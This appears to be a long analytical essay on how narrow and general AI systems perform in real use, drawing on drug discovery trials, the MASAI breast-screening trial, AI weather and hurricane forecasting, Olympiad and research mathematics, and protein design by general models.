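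With so few patients, chance alone could just about explain the difference between the groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group, which by a rough calculation puts the difference anywhere between about −10 and 250 ml. Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, says that none of the seven had events related to the treatment, but the trial was too small to settle that either. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and Insilico's chief executive was the paper's corresponding author.

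There is no later result yet. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase 3 trial that will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, so full results can't arrive before the second half of 2027. The outcome is hard to predict. In October 2026, *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a 52-week phase 3 trial of admilparant, another drug for the same disease, in about 1,255 patients. The lower dose clearly beat the placebo, but the higher dose missed statistical significance, which nobody could have predicted from a protein structure.

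### The steps that prediction doesn't shorten

Insilico says it reaches a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. If its figures are right, that saves one to three years. If a drug normally takes three years to design and nine more to test, cutting design to one year shortens the whole process from twelve years to ten. Even instant design would leave the nine years of testing.

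Much of the remaining time is spent waiting. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) points out that a trial of five-year remission takes at least five years, however well the drug is designed. A blood test or scan that reliably predicted the outcome would shorten the wait, and AI might help to find one. But researchers would need results from full-length trials to check that it predicts remission.

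AI can give drug development a quicker start, but according to AJMC, Insilico's own researchers acknowledge that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 at about the same rate as others. Transformer reports that, as of 2026, no drug openly described as AI-discovered has reached the market.

### Does curing disease need smarter AI?

In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky argues that the larger obstacles to curing cancer are the complexity of biology, poor data and badly aligned incentives, rather than a shortage of intelligence. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For any hard problem, she would first ask whether more intelligence is needed and, if so, whether present AI can already supply it. As IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) summarises her view, AI can't analyse patient data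 that nobody collected, and a treatment is flawed if it bankrupts the people who need it. She describes American healthcare as a system in which everyone can see the decline but nobody can stop it alone. She would rather spend money on practical AI tools for drug development and bureaucracy than on superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks far more is possible. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works for days or weeks on its own, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would direct experiments as well as analyse them. He argues that it could compress decades of progress in biology into five to ten years, though he accepts that the speed of the physical world may be a limit.

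AlphaFold supports Javorsky's point about data. The Protein Data Bank gave DeepMind a large, tidy archive in which every example had a measurable right answer. Cancer researchers have no comparable archive. Transformer notes that cancer is more than 200 diseases, that measuring what is in a cell kills it, and that many old results sit in notebooks or on obsolete disks with important details missing.

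But AlphaFold also shows that a better algorithm can solve what looks like a shortage of laboratory data. In 2016, one could have blamed the shortage of protein structures on slow laboratory work, since each structure took months or years to measure. Yet the archive of measured structures was already large, and a better algorithm made it possible to predict difficult proteins on which earlier programs had failed. Better algorithms might also make up for some of the apparent shortage of medical data, and a smarter system might choose more informative experiments. Javorsky's argument shows that intelligence alone isn't enough to cure cancer, but it doesn't show that more intelligence would add little.

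Her claim that present AI already helps holds up for the early stages of research. It is weaker for later stages, where the phase 2 failure rate hasn't improved. This lack of improvement counts against optimism about today's specialised tools at least as much as against Amodei, who is talking about more capable AI.

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how good the new drugs would be. In 2026, Transformer reports, he predicted many treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and asked regulators to prepare for them. Statistics give him some support, because a trial needs fewer patients when a drug has a large effect. A common rule of thumb is

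patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

where the standard deviation measures how much results vary between patients. In the rentosertib trial it was about 180 ml. To detect an effect of 60 ml reliably, a trial would need 16 × 3² = 144 patients per group. If the effect were 120 ml, 36 would do. Doubling the effect cuts the number to a quarter.

A drug with a large effect still needs as much safety testing. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case. Researchers also can't learn what happens after five years on a drug from people who have taken it for one. Smarter AI would therefore increase the number of successful drugs more than it would shorten the time each one takes. Many drugs can go through trials at the same time, so a decade might be enough for a great many cures if most candidates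 worked at the first attempt, but nothing in the record so far suggests that they would. General models have begun to do specialist work, including protein design by OpenAI's GPT-6 models, but a designed protein still has to go through the development and testing that rentosertib has been in for years.

On present evidence, Javorsky is right about what slows medicine down now, and Amodei's timetable is a guess about AI that has no clinical record to test it against. Amodei seems to recognise the gap between promises and results. In the 2026 posts that Transformer quotes, he said it was accurate to criticise AI companies, including his own, for not yet delivering on their big promises.

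The disagreement matters because it affects how much people would lose by stopping short of superintelligence. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, so even a small chance of curing it a few years sooner is very valuable. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) describes how the promise of a cure can make anyone who wants to slow down seem willing to let people die. That accusation is fair only if superintelligence would bring the cure sooner, and it ignores the people superintelligence might kill. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer, but Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" if that allows more care with AI.

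### Misuse of specialised models

Like social media feeds, a specialised biological model can be narrow and still be unsafe. A model that helps researchers design proteins or other molecules for medicine might help somebody else design harmful ones. The model wouldn't have to malfunction or pursue a goal of its own, since the intention would come from the user.

Free release makes misuse harder to control. AlphaFold 2 spread quickly partly because DeepMind gave away the code and the predictions. A developer that did the same with a more dangerous design model could not recall the copies or see how people used them. Developers can limit access to the riskiest models, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and orders. Both precautions put some burden on legitimate researchers, who make up most of the users.

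## Breast screening and weather forecasting: narrow systems tested in service

Researchers can compare AI systems for breast screening and weather forecasting directly with the services they assist or replace, whereas a drug that begins with an AI prediction needs years of trials before anyone knows whether it helps patients. Swedish researchers compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard service in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, and forecasters compare AI and conventional forecasts every day. AI did well in both, but nobody yet knows whether it prevents deaths from breast cancer, and AI weather models still depend on the physics-based models they outperform.

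### How the Swedish trial used AI

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

The AI was Transpara, a commercial program. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that its makers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers. The collection also included earlier scans in which radiologists had missed a visible tumour, so the program could learn from some of the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

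Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans get each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In older records, scans that scored 10 contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, so a second reader is most useful there. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them.

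Radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the top 1 per cent for risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39 per cent of the women in that group.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers each method found and how much work it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's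 *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Share of women | 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 1.4% (1.3–1.6) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |

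Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers (9 to 51 per cent) with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The new procedure combined the AI's scores, its marks and the choice of one or two readers, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

The trial found 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Lund University's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" is true of the counts but makes the result sound clearer than it is. The researchers had designed the trial to check that AI led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers, and it passed that test narrowly.

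Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. The calculation is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

which gives 338 ÷ 420 with AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. The two totals, 420 and 355, should be close, because random groups of this size ought to develop cancer at about the same rate. Chance could account for part of the gap of 65. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light at a later screening, or that would never have caused any harm. Finding the first kind early may save lives. Finding the second kind is overdiagnosis, and it means treatment for nothing.

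The types of tumour found give mixed evidence on whether the extra detections were overdiagnosis or cancers found earlier. AI did not increase detection of the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue and is a common source of overdiagnosis. Screening with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the slowest-growing, with 100 found in the AI group and 67 in the other. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening would be good evidence that most of the extra detections were cancers found earlier.

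In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Deaths are much rarer than diagnoses and often come many years later, so measuring them would take a longer follow-up and probably a larger trial. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not assess costs. Many Swedish regions have started to use the method anyway, according to Lund University. That seems reasonable for a programme like Sweden's, since the reduction in readings is large and well established and there is no sign that it caused more cancers to be missed.

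### Do doctors lose skill?

Using AI can also change how well doctors work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795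 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5).

This was not a randomised comparison, and the doctors became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations almost doubled. The mix of patients may also have changed. The detection rate with AI switched on was only 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had achieved alone before AI arrived, whereas randomised trials elsewhere found that AI raises the rate by about 8 points. If the workload or the mix of patients explains that low rate, it probably also explains part of the fall without AI.

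Budzyń and colleagues have a different explanation, which would affect how people interpret AI trials in general. Doctors in a trial's control group may have become used to AI and be less attentive without it, so AI looks better than it would against doctors who had never used it. MASAI is open to the same objection because its radiologists worked both with and without AI, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. Their detection rate without AI was 5.1 per 1,000 for the first 40,000 women and 5.0 for the whole control group, which doesn't suggest a large decline, though a small one would be hard to detect.

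Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no loss of skill. They followed colonoscopies for three years at one hospital with AI in half the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. In rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas stayed good, and the weaker ones neither improved nor got worse. This study was not randomised either. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same group acknowledges that more invasive cancers were found in the rooms without AI, which they attribute mainly to unrecorded differences between patients. They think the studies of lost skill differ too much in method to support a firm conclusion.

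Reliance on AI can also cause mistakes while the AI is in use. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. The researchers had chosen a set of scans with many AI errors, so the effect in ordinary screening would be smaller. A falsely reassuring score could have had the same effect in MASAI, but the missed tumours would then have tended to appear as interval cancers, which did not increase.

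A hospital that adopts AI therefore has good reason to keep measuring how well its doctors perform without it, because they will have to rely on their own skill whenever the software fails or misses something.

### How a network forecasts the weather

In a conventional forecast, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how air and moisture will move between them, a few minutes at a time. An AI weather model learns from past weather instead of applying these laws.

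The data on past weather come mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services. ECMWF combined old observations from weather stations, balloons and satellites with a physics-based model to fill the large gaps in those observations. ERA5 provides an hourly estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere over several decades.

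ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), represents the atmosphere at about half a million points on the globe, roughly 31 km apart. At each point it has numbers for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 heights. Training shows the network the state at two moments six hours apart, and the network predicts the state six hours later:

state in 6 hours = network(state now, state 6 hours ago)

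The software then uses the prediction as input and repeats the step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Small errors carry over from each step to the next, so developers also train the network on several steps in a row to teach it to limit how much the errors grow.

The training objective can make forecasts too mild. Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability, and bring winds of 40 metres per second to that town and none to the other. A forecast of 40 for one town and 0 for the other is exactly right half the time. When it is wrong, its squared error is 40² + 40² = 3,200, so the average is 1,600. A forecast of 20 metres per second for both towns always has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore produce the second forecast, even though it describes something that can't happen.

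The ensemble version of AIFS reduces this problem. It produces 51 different forecasts, and its training uses a score that takes account of how far apart they are:

score = average distance from the forecasts to the truth − ½ × average distance between forecasts

A lower score is better. If half the forecasts put the storm at A and half at B, the score for each town is about 20 − 10 = 10. If all the forecasts predict 20 for both towns, the score is 20 − 0 = 20. Training now favours forecasts that each show a realistic storm but differ in where it goes.

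### The European Centre's record

ECMWF has run the single-forecast version of AIFS alongside its physics-based model since 25 February 2025, and the ensemble version since 1 July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that both beat their physics-based counterparts on most measures, typically with errors 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range (up to about 15 days). Rainfall forecasts improved by about 10 per cent, which makes them as good as physics-based forecasts issued half a day to a day later.

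AIFS did this against a strong baseline. ECMWF had upgraded the physics-based model in November 2024, bringing the largest improvement in the ensemble's upper-air forecasts since 2011. AIFS was also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones would go, but worse at predicting their strength, which it underestimated.

ECMWF (2025) estimates that its AI model uses about a thousandth of the energy its physics-based model needs to make a forecast. That figure leaves out training, and ECMWF still has to run the physics-based model. But because each AI forecast takes so little computing, it is practical to run many more of them, and weather services without a supercomputer can run a good model of their own.

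### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind released a model specifically for tropical cyclones in June 2025. It was trained on past global weather and 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The records give each storm's measured strength, which ERA5 often understates, and this may be why the model has avoided AIFS's weakness.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, the Google model's forecasts of a storm's position five days ahead were off by an average of 165 nautical miles (306 km), compared with 360 (667 km) for the US government's global model. These early figures, for 13 named storms, come from an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's New Hurricane Model Was Breathtakingly Good This Season*. The Google model also regularly beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, a harder test because the center's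 experts consult many models before they decide. It made the best forecasts of storm strength for most periods, just ahead of the official ones, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

With only thirteen storms, luck could have affected the result, so the next season was an important check. Up to 6 September 2026, the Google model was again the most accurate publicly available guide to storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific (Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026)). The comparison came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, not from Google.

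Google DeepMind (2026) estimates that the model gives forecasters an extra day, since its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. The company also says the model helped the Hurricane Center predict in 2025 that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. One of the centre's officers told the National Weather Service that it had tested AI models with its partners before relying on them, and began using them as guidance that season. The model may therefore account for some of the accuracy of the official forecasts it is now compared with.

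### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Most Indian farmers depend on the summer monsoon, and those who sow too early can lose their seed in a dry spell. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages forecasting, up to four weeks ahead, when steady rain would reach their area. The forecasts blended AIFS, more than a century of rainfall records and NeuralGCM, a Google model that uses physics equations for large-scale air movements and a neural network for the rest.

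That year the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for about three weeks, as the forecasts had predicted. The pause was the most useful thing for them to get right, but one season is little evidence of their average accuracy. The service cost little for the number of people it reached, because the models already existed and the messages went through a system the ministry had in place.

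In phone surveys in two states, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their plans, for example by sowing at a different time. The surveys had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the forecasts raised harvests or incomes. Fiona Burlig and her co-authors had earlier run a randomised trial in the state of Telangana with a forecast that did not use these AI models. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would be late planted less land, which suggests that accurate forecasts affect important decisions.

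### Record-breaking weather and the need for physics

A model that learns from past weather may do badly in unprecedented weather. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and their co-authors tested this in 2025 on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model beat several leading AI models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, although those models often forecast ordinary days better. The AI models tended to predict temperatures close to the old record, and their errors grew with the margin by which the actual weather broke it.

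An experiment by Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and their colleagues helps to explain why. They removed all strong tropical cyclones from a network's training data, and its forecasts of the strongest ones were then far too weak. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the network could still forecast them there because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. This may be how an AI model could forecast Melissa's strength, which was extreme for Jamaica but not for the world. A network has no similar example to learn from when a heatwave is hotter than anything on record, and climate change makes such heatwaves more common.

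ECMWF staff acknowledge in a set of slides that AIFS captures extremes but misjudges the size of some. They also say it is limited by the quality of its training data, which come from the physics-based system. AIFS still depends on that system after training, because each forecast starts from the system's estimate of current conditions.

ECMWF (2026) describes a fault in AIFS known as "rain pox". An update to the physics-based model changed the soil moisture figures that AIFS received, and AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. Rain makes soil wet, but the network had learned to treat wet soil as a sign of rain, and the error stayed hidden until the soil figures changed. Staff corrected the figures and retrained the network to give soil moisture less weight, which also improved its scores slightly.

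In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt, still at the research stage, to remove the dependence by training a network to forecast directly from observations. For now, ECMWF aims to combine the two approaches rather than replace the physics-based one (*Newsletter No. 187*, 2026). The physics-based model also has a finer grid, at 9 km compared with 31 km.

### Why these systems were easy to test

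Both tasks have clear limits. The screening AI takes a mammogram and returns a risk score, so the Swedish researchers could change one step of screening and leave the rest alone. Both tasks also have a right answer that doesn't depend on the AI. Screening results can be checked against a biopsy or two years of follow-up, and forecasts against the weather that follows. Each task also had an existing service, which set the standard for judging the AI.

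Social media feeds meet the first condition but not the second, since a click doesn't show whether a post was worth reading. Some medical software has the same problem. Sánchez describes a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future spending as a stand-in for illness, and because less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it passed over many who needed help. The program predicted spending accurately, so a test against that objective would not have revealed the problem.

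People may not test a system even when they can. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Individual doctors had not noticed these failures because they saw one alert at a time.

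A general-purpose model can take the same tests as a narrow one. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Sánchez suggests that doctors can check a marked spot on a scan at a glance, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. That is a guess, and newer models might give a different result.

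One good test of a narrow system can cover nearly everything people use it for, which is one reason some people want public bodies to prefer narrow tools. MASAI, for example, tested Transpara on the job it does. By contrast, a trial of a language model's diagnoses reveals little about its legal advice or its behaviour as an agent.

Test results from one place may not hold in another, or for long. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites. The system had done well on 115,973 older mammograms, but the live scans differed enough that it needed a new threshold for flagging cancer. Forecasters can discover such a problem within days by comparing their predictions with the weather. A screening programme may have to wait two years to learn which cancers appeared between screenings,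 so it needs other checks in the meantime, such as watching for sudden changes in the system's scores.

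## Mathematics and protein design: general models against specialised ones

In 2025, general-purpose models overtook the systems that Google DeepMind had built for mathematics only a year earlier. This happened even though mathematics ought to suit specialised systems, as well-defined tasks like breast screening and weather forecasting do, because its rules are exact and software can check a proof. General models have since begun to compete with specialised ones in protein design too. These are the hardest cases so far for claim 2, that narrow systems can supply most of what people want from AI.

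### From AlphaProof to general models

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students get nine hours in total.

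AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that uses a small program to check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. AlphaProof's network suggested next steps, and a search tried them out. Whenever the search reached a complete proof, the network trained on it, much as AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* describes how AlphaGeometry 2 relied on a formal language for geometry and a deduction engine, guided by a learned model. The engine works out what follows from the diagram, and if that isn't enough for a proof, the model suggests an extra point or line. For example, to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, one can draw a line from the top corner to the middle of the base. The engine can then show that the two halves match.

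At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. They also solved that year's geometry problem without a geometry engine. Google had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of worked solutions, but it was still a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model.

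Much of the improvement came from a training method that works in many fields. Developers give a model problems whose answers software can check, let it write long chains of reasoning, and reward the chains that end in a correct answer. Over many problems, the model gets better at trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again.

### The 722 manuscripts

By October 2026, general models were solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents results from an unreleased internal model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came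 from a single AI agent working from a single prompt.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of all the problems it attempted. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find just by trying many cases. Most of the others were general proofs.

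Each result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro subscribers normally get, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Including failures, OpenAI paid for about 17 attempts per full solution, which would total $1,700 to $17,000 if every attempt cost the same. Even the higher figure is less than a mathematician earns in the months or years that an open problem can take.

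In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture later in October and that the proof was formalised in Lean a day later. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus.

Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. A reader doesn't have to follow such a proof to know that it works, but does have to check that the formal statement matches the original question. If the question is about all whole numbers and the Lean version covers only positive ones, Lean will accept a proof that leaves out zero.

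Humans have to check proofs that have no Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error, which also invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Lean is a very narrow tool. It can't discover an interesting proof on its own, but it can check a proof written by a general model, so people can rely on the result without trusting the model. Better general models have therefore made this specialised tool more useful.

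Mathematics still counts against the strong form of claim 2, because the specialised systems fell behind even with exact rules and automatic checking. A system trained only on mathematics might have done just as well with the same computing power, but nobody has published that comparison. Such a system would also need a good deal of ordinary language to read the problems and the related literature, and AlphaProof itself was built around a language model. A better defence of the claim is that open problems in mathematics are a small part of what people want from AI, and success there may not carry over to fields without anything like Lean.

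### GPT-6 designs proteins

Protein design has no equivalent of Lean, because the only sure way to find out whether a design works is to make it. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. A designer works in the other direction, choosing a shape that should stick to a target and then looking for a sequence that will fold into that shape. RFdiffusion, a leading specialised model, generates shapes by diffusion, the method AlphaFold 3 uses for its final stage. Other specialised programs usually choose the amino acids and predict whether the chain will fold as planned.

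On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design both protein shapes and sequences using reasoning and ordinary code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes how a model designed a small protein to bind IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

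The protein company Onava made and tested 322 small proteins based on shapes that GPT-6.2 had designed for five targets. Thirty-five of them, or 10.9 per cent, bound their target. Every target had at least one success, but the number varied widely. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), by oaoage, lists 18 for the inflammation protein IL-17A and only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells.

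Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for these proteins and helped choose which candidates Onava would test, so GPT-6.2 did not achieve the 10.9 per cent success rate alone. RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19 per cent, according to 凤凰网. The two experiments used different sets of targets, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that GPT-6.2 designs better shapes than RFdiffusion.

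In a further experiment, OpenAI's models took six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and rewrote the sequences of the parts that touch the target. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70 per cent) bound it. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigns (66 per cent) still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9 per cent, presumably because each design began with an antibody that already worked.

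OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computer benchmarks, which involve no laboratory work. An internal research model did best on most of them. The figures here come from oaoage:

| Task | OpenAI model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed structural feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
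| Predict how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7 per cent figure is for the internal model. GPT-6.2's score for designing shapes was slightly below RFdiffusion's. The 93 per cent figure is for GPT-6.2, but OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. A general model trained on a vast amount of scientific writing may have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* had also warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not make a model more useful. The laboratory results therefore deserve more weight, and they are less favourable to GPT-6.2.

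Specialised systems are clearly ahead on one task, predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. AlphaFold was built to do this, and OpenAI's models are weak at it. But general models are improving quickly. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to a few organisations in June, scored 0.41 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57.

*LiveProteinBench* (2025) tests language models on recent protein data to avoid the memorisation problem. The models' results depended more on how much computing they used per question than on how many weights they had. This suggests that the long reasoning that helped with Olympiad problems also helps with proteins, though it makes each answer slower and more expensive.

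### The argument for generality

The best-known argument for general methods is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, but in the long run simpler methods that could use more computing power beat those systems. Chess programs with rules that captured how grandmasters think lost to programs that searched more positions, and speech systems that modelled the vocal tract lost to ones that learned from recordings. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the hand-built knowledge usually helped at first and satisfied the people who had added it.

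The bitter lesson is about methods, though, and a specialised model can follow it by using a general method for a narrow task, as three examples show. AlphaZero learned chess without being taught human strategy, but it only plays board games. AlphaFold 3 replaced part of AlphaFold 2 with something simpler and models molecules better. In 2025 OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a protein model, and found that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do.

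Supporters of generality therefore need another argument. One candidate is transfer, in which learning one subject helps with another. Protein design draws on geometry, chemistry and programming, and a general model is trained on all three. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that its models' reasoning and code suggest they use knowledge from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. That is plausible, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced the answer. A proper test would train two models identically, except for leaving a subject such as physics out of one model's training data, and then compare the proteins they design.

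A general model is also convenient because there is only one model to maintain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data and tests software. A biologist and an office manager can use the same model, and a company that sells to both can afford far more training than one that sells only to biologists. *AMix-2* (2026) applies the idea on a smaller scale. It represents English and protein sequences in a shared vocabulary, so one model can both reason about proteins and design them. Researchers would otherwise need a separate model for each task.

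The commercial argument may be the strongest of these. If most of the money and computing power goes into general models, they can overtake specialised ones even on tasks where a specialised model with the same resources would perform better.

### The argument for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson. They expect that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they think the system will still do better if it specialises in proteins. They rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Suppose a program is given the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next one. Among all possible sequences that begin this way, 0 and 1 come next equally often, so predicting that the pattern will continue is no more accurate than predicting that it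 will break.

The theorem is correct, but it averages over every possible problem, and most possible problems are noise. Real-world patterns often continue, and the ability to spot a mistake in an argument is useful in both algebra and chemistry. So the theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem, which nobody needs, but leaves open whether one system could be best at most of the problems people care about.

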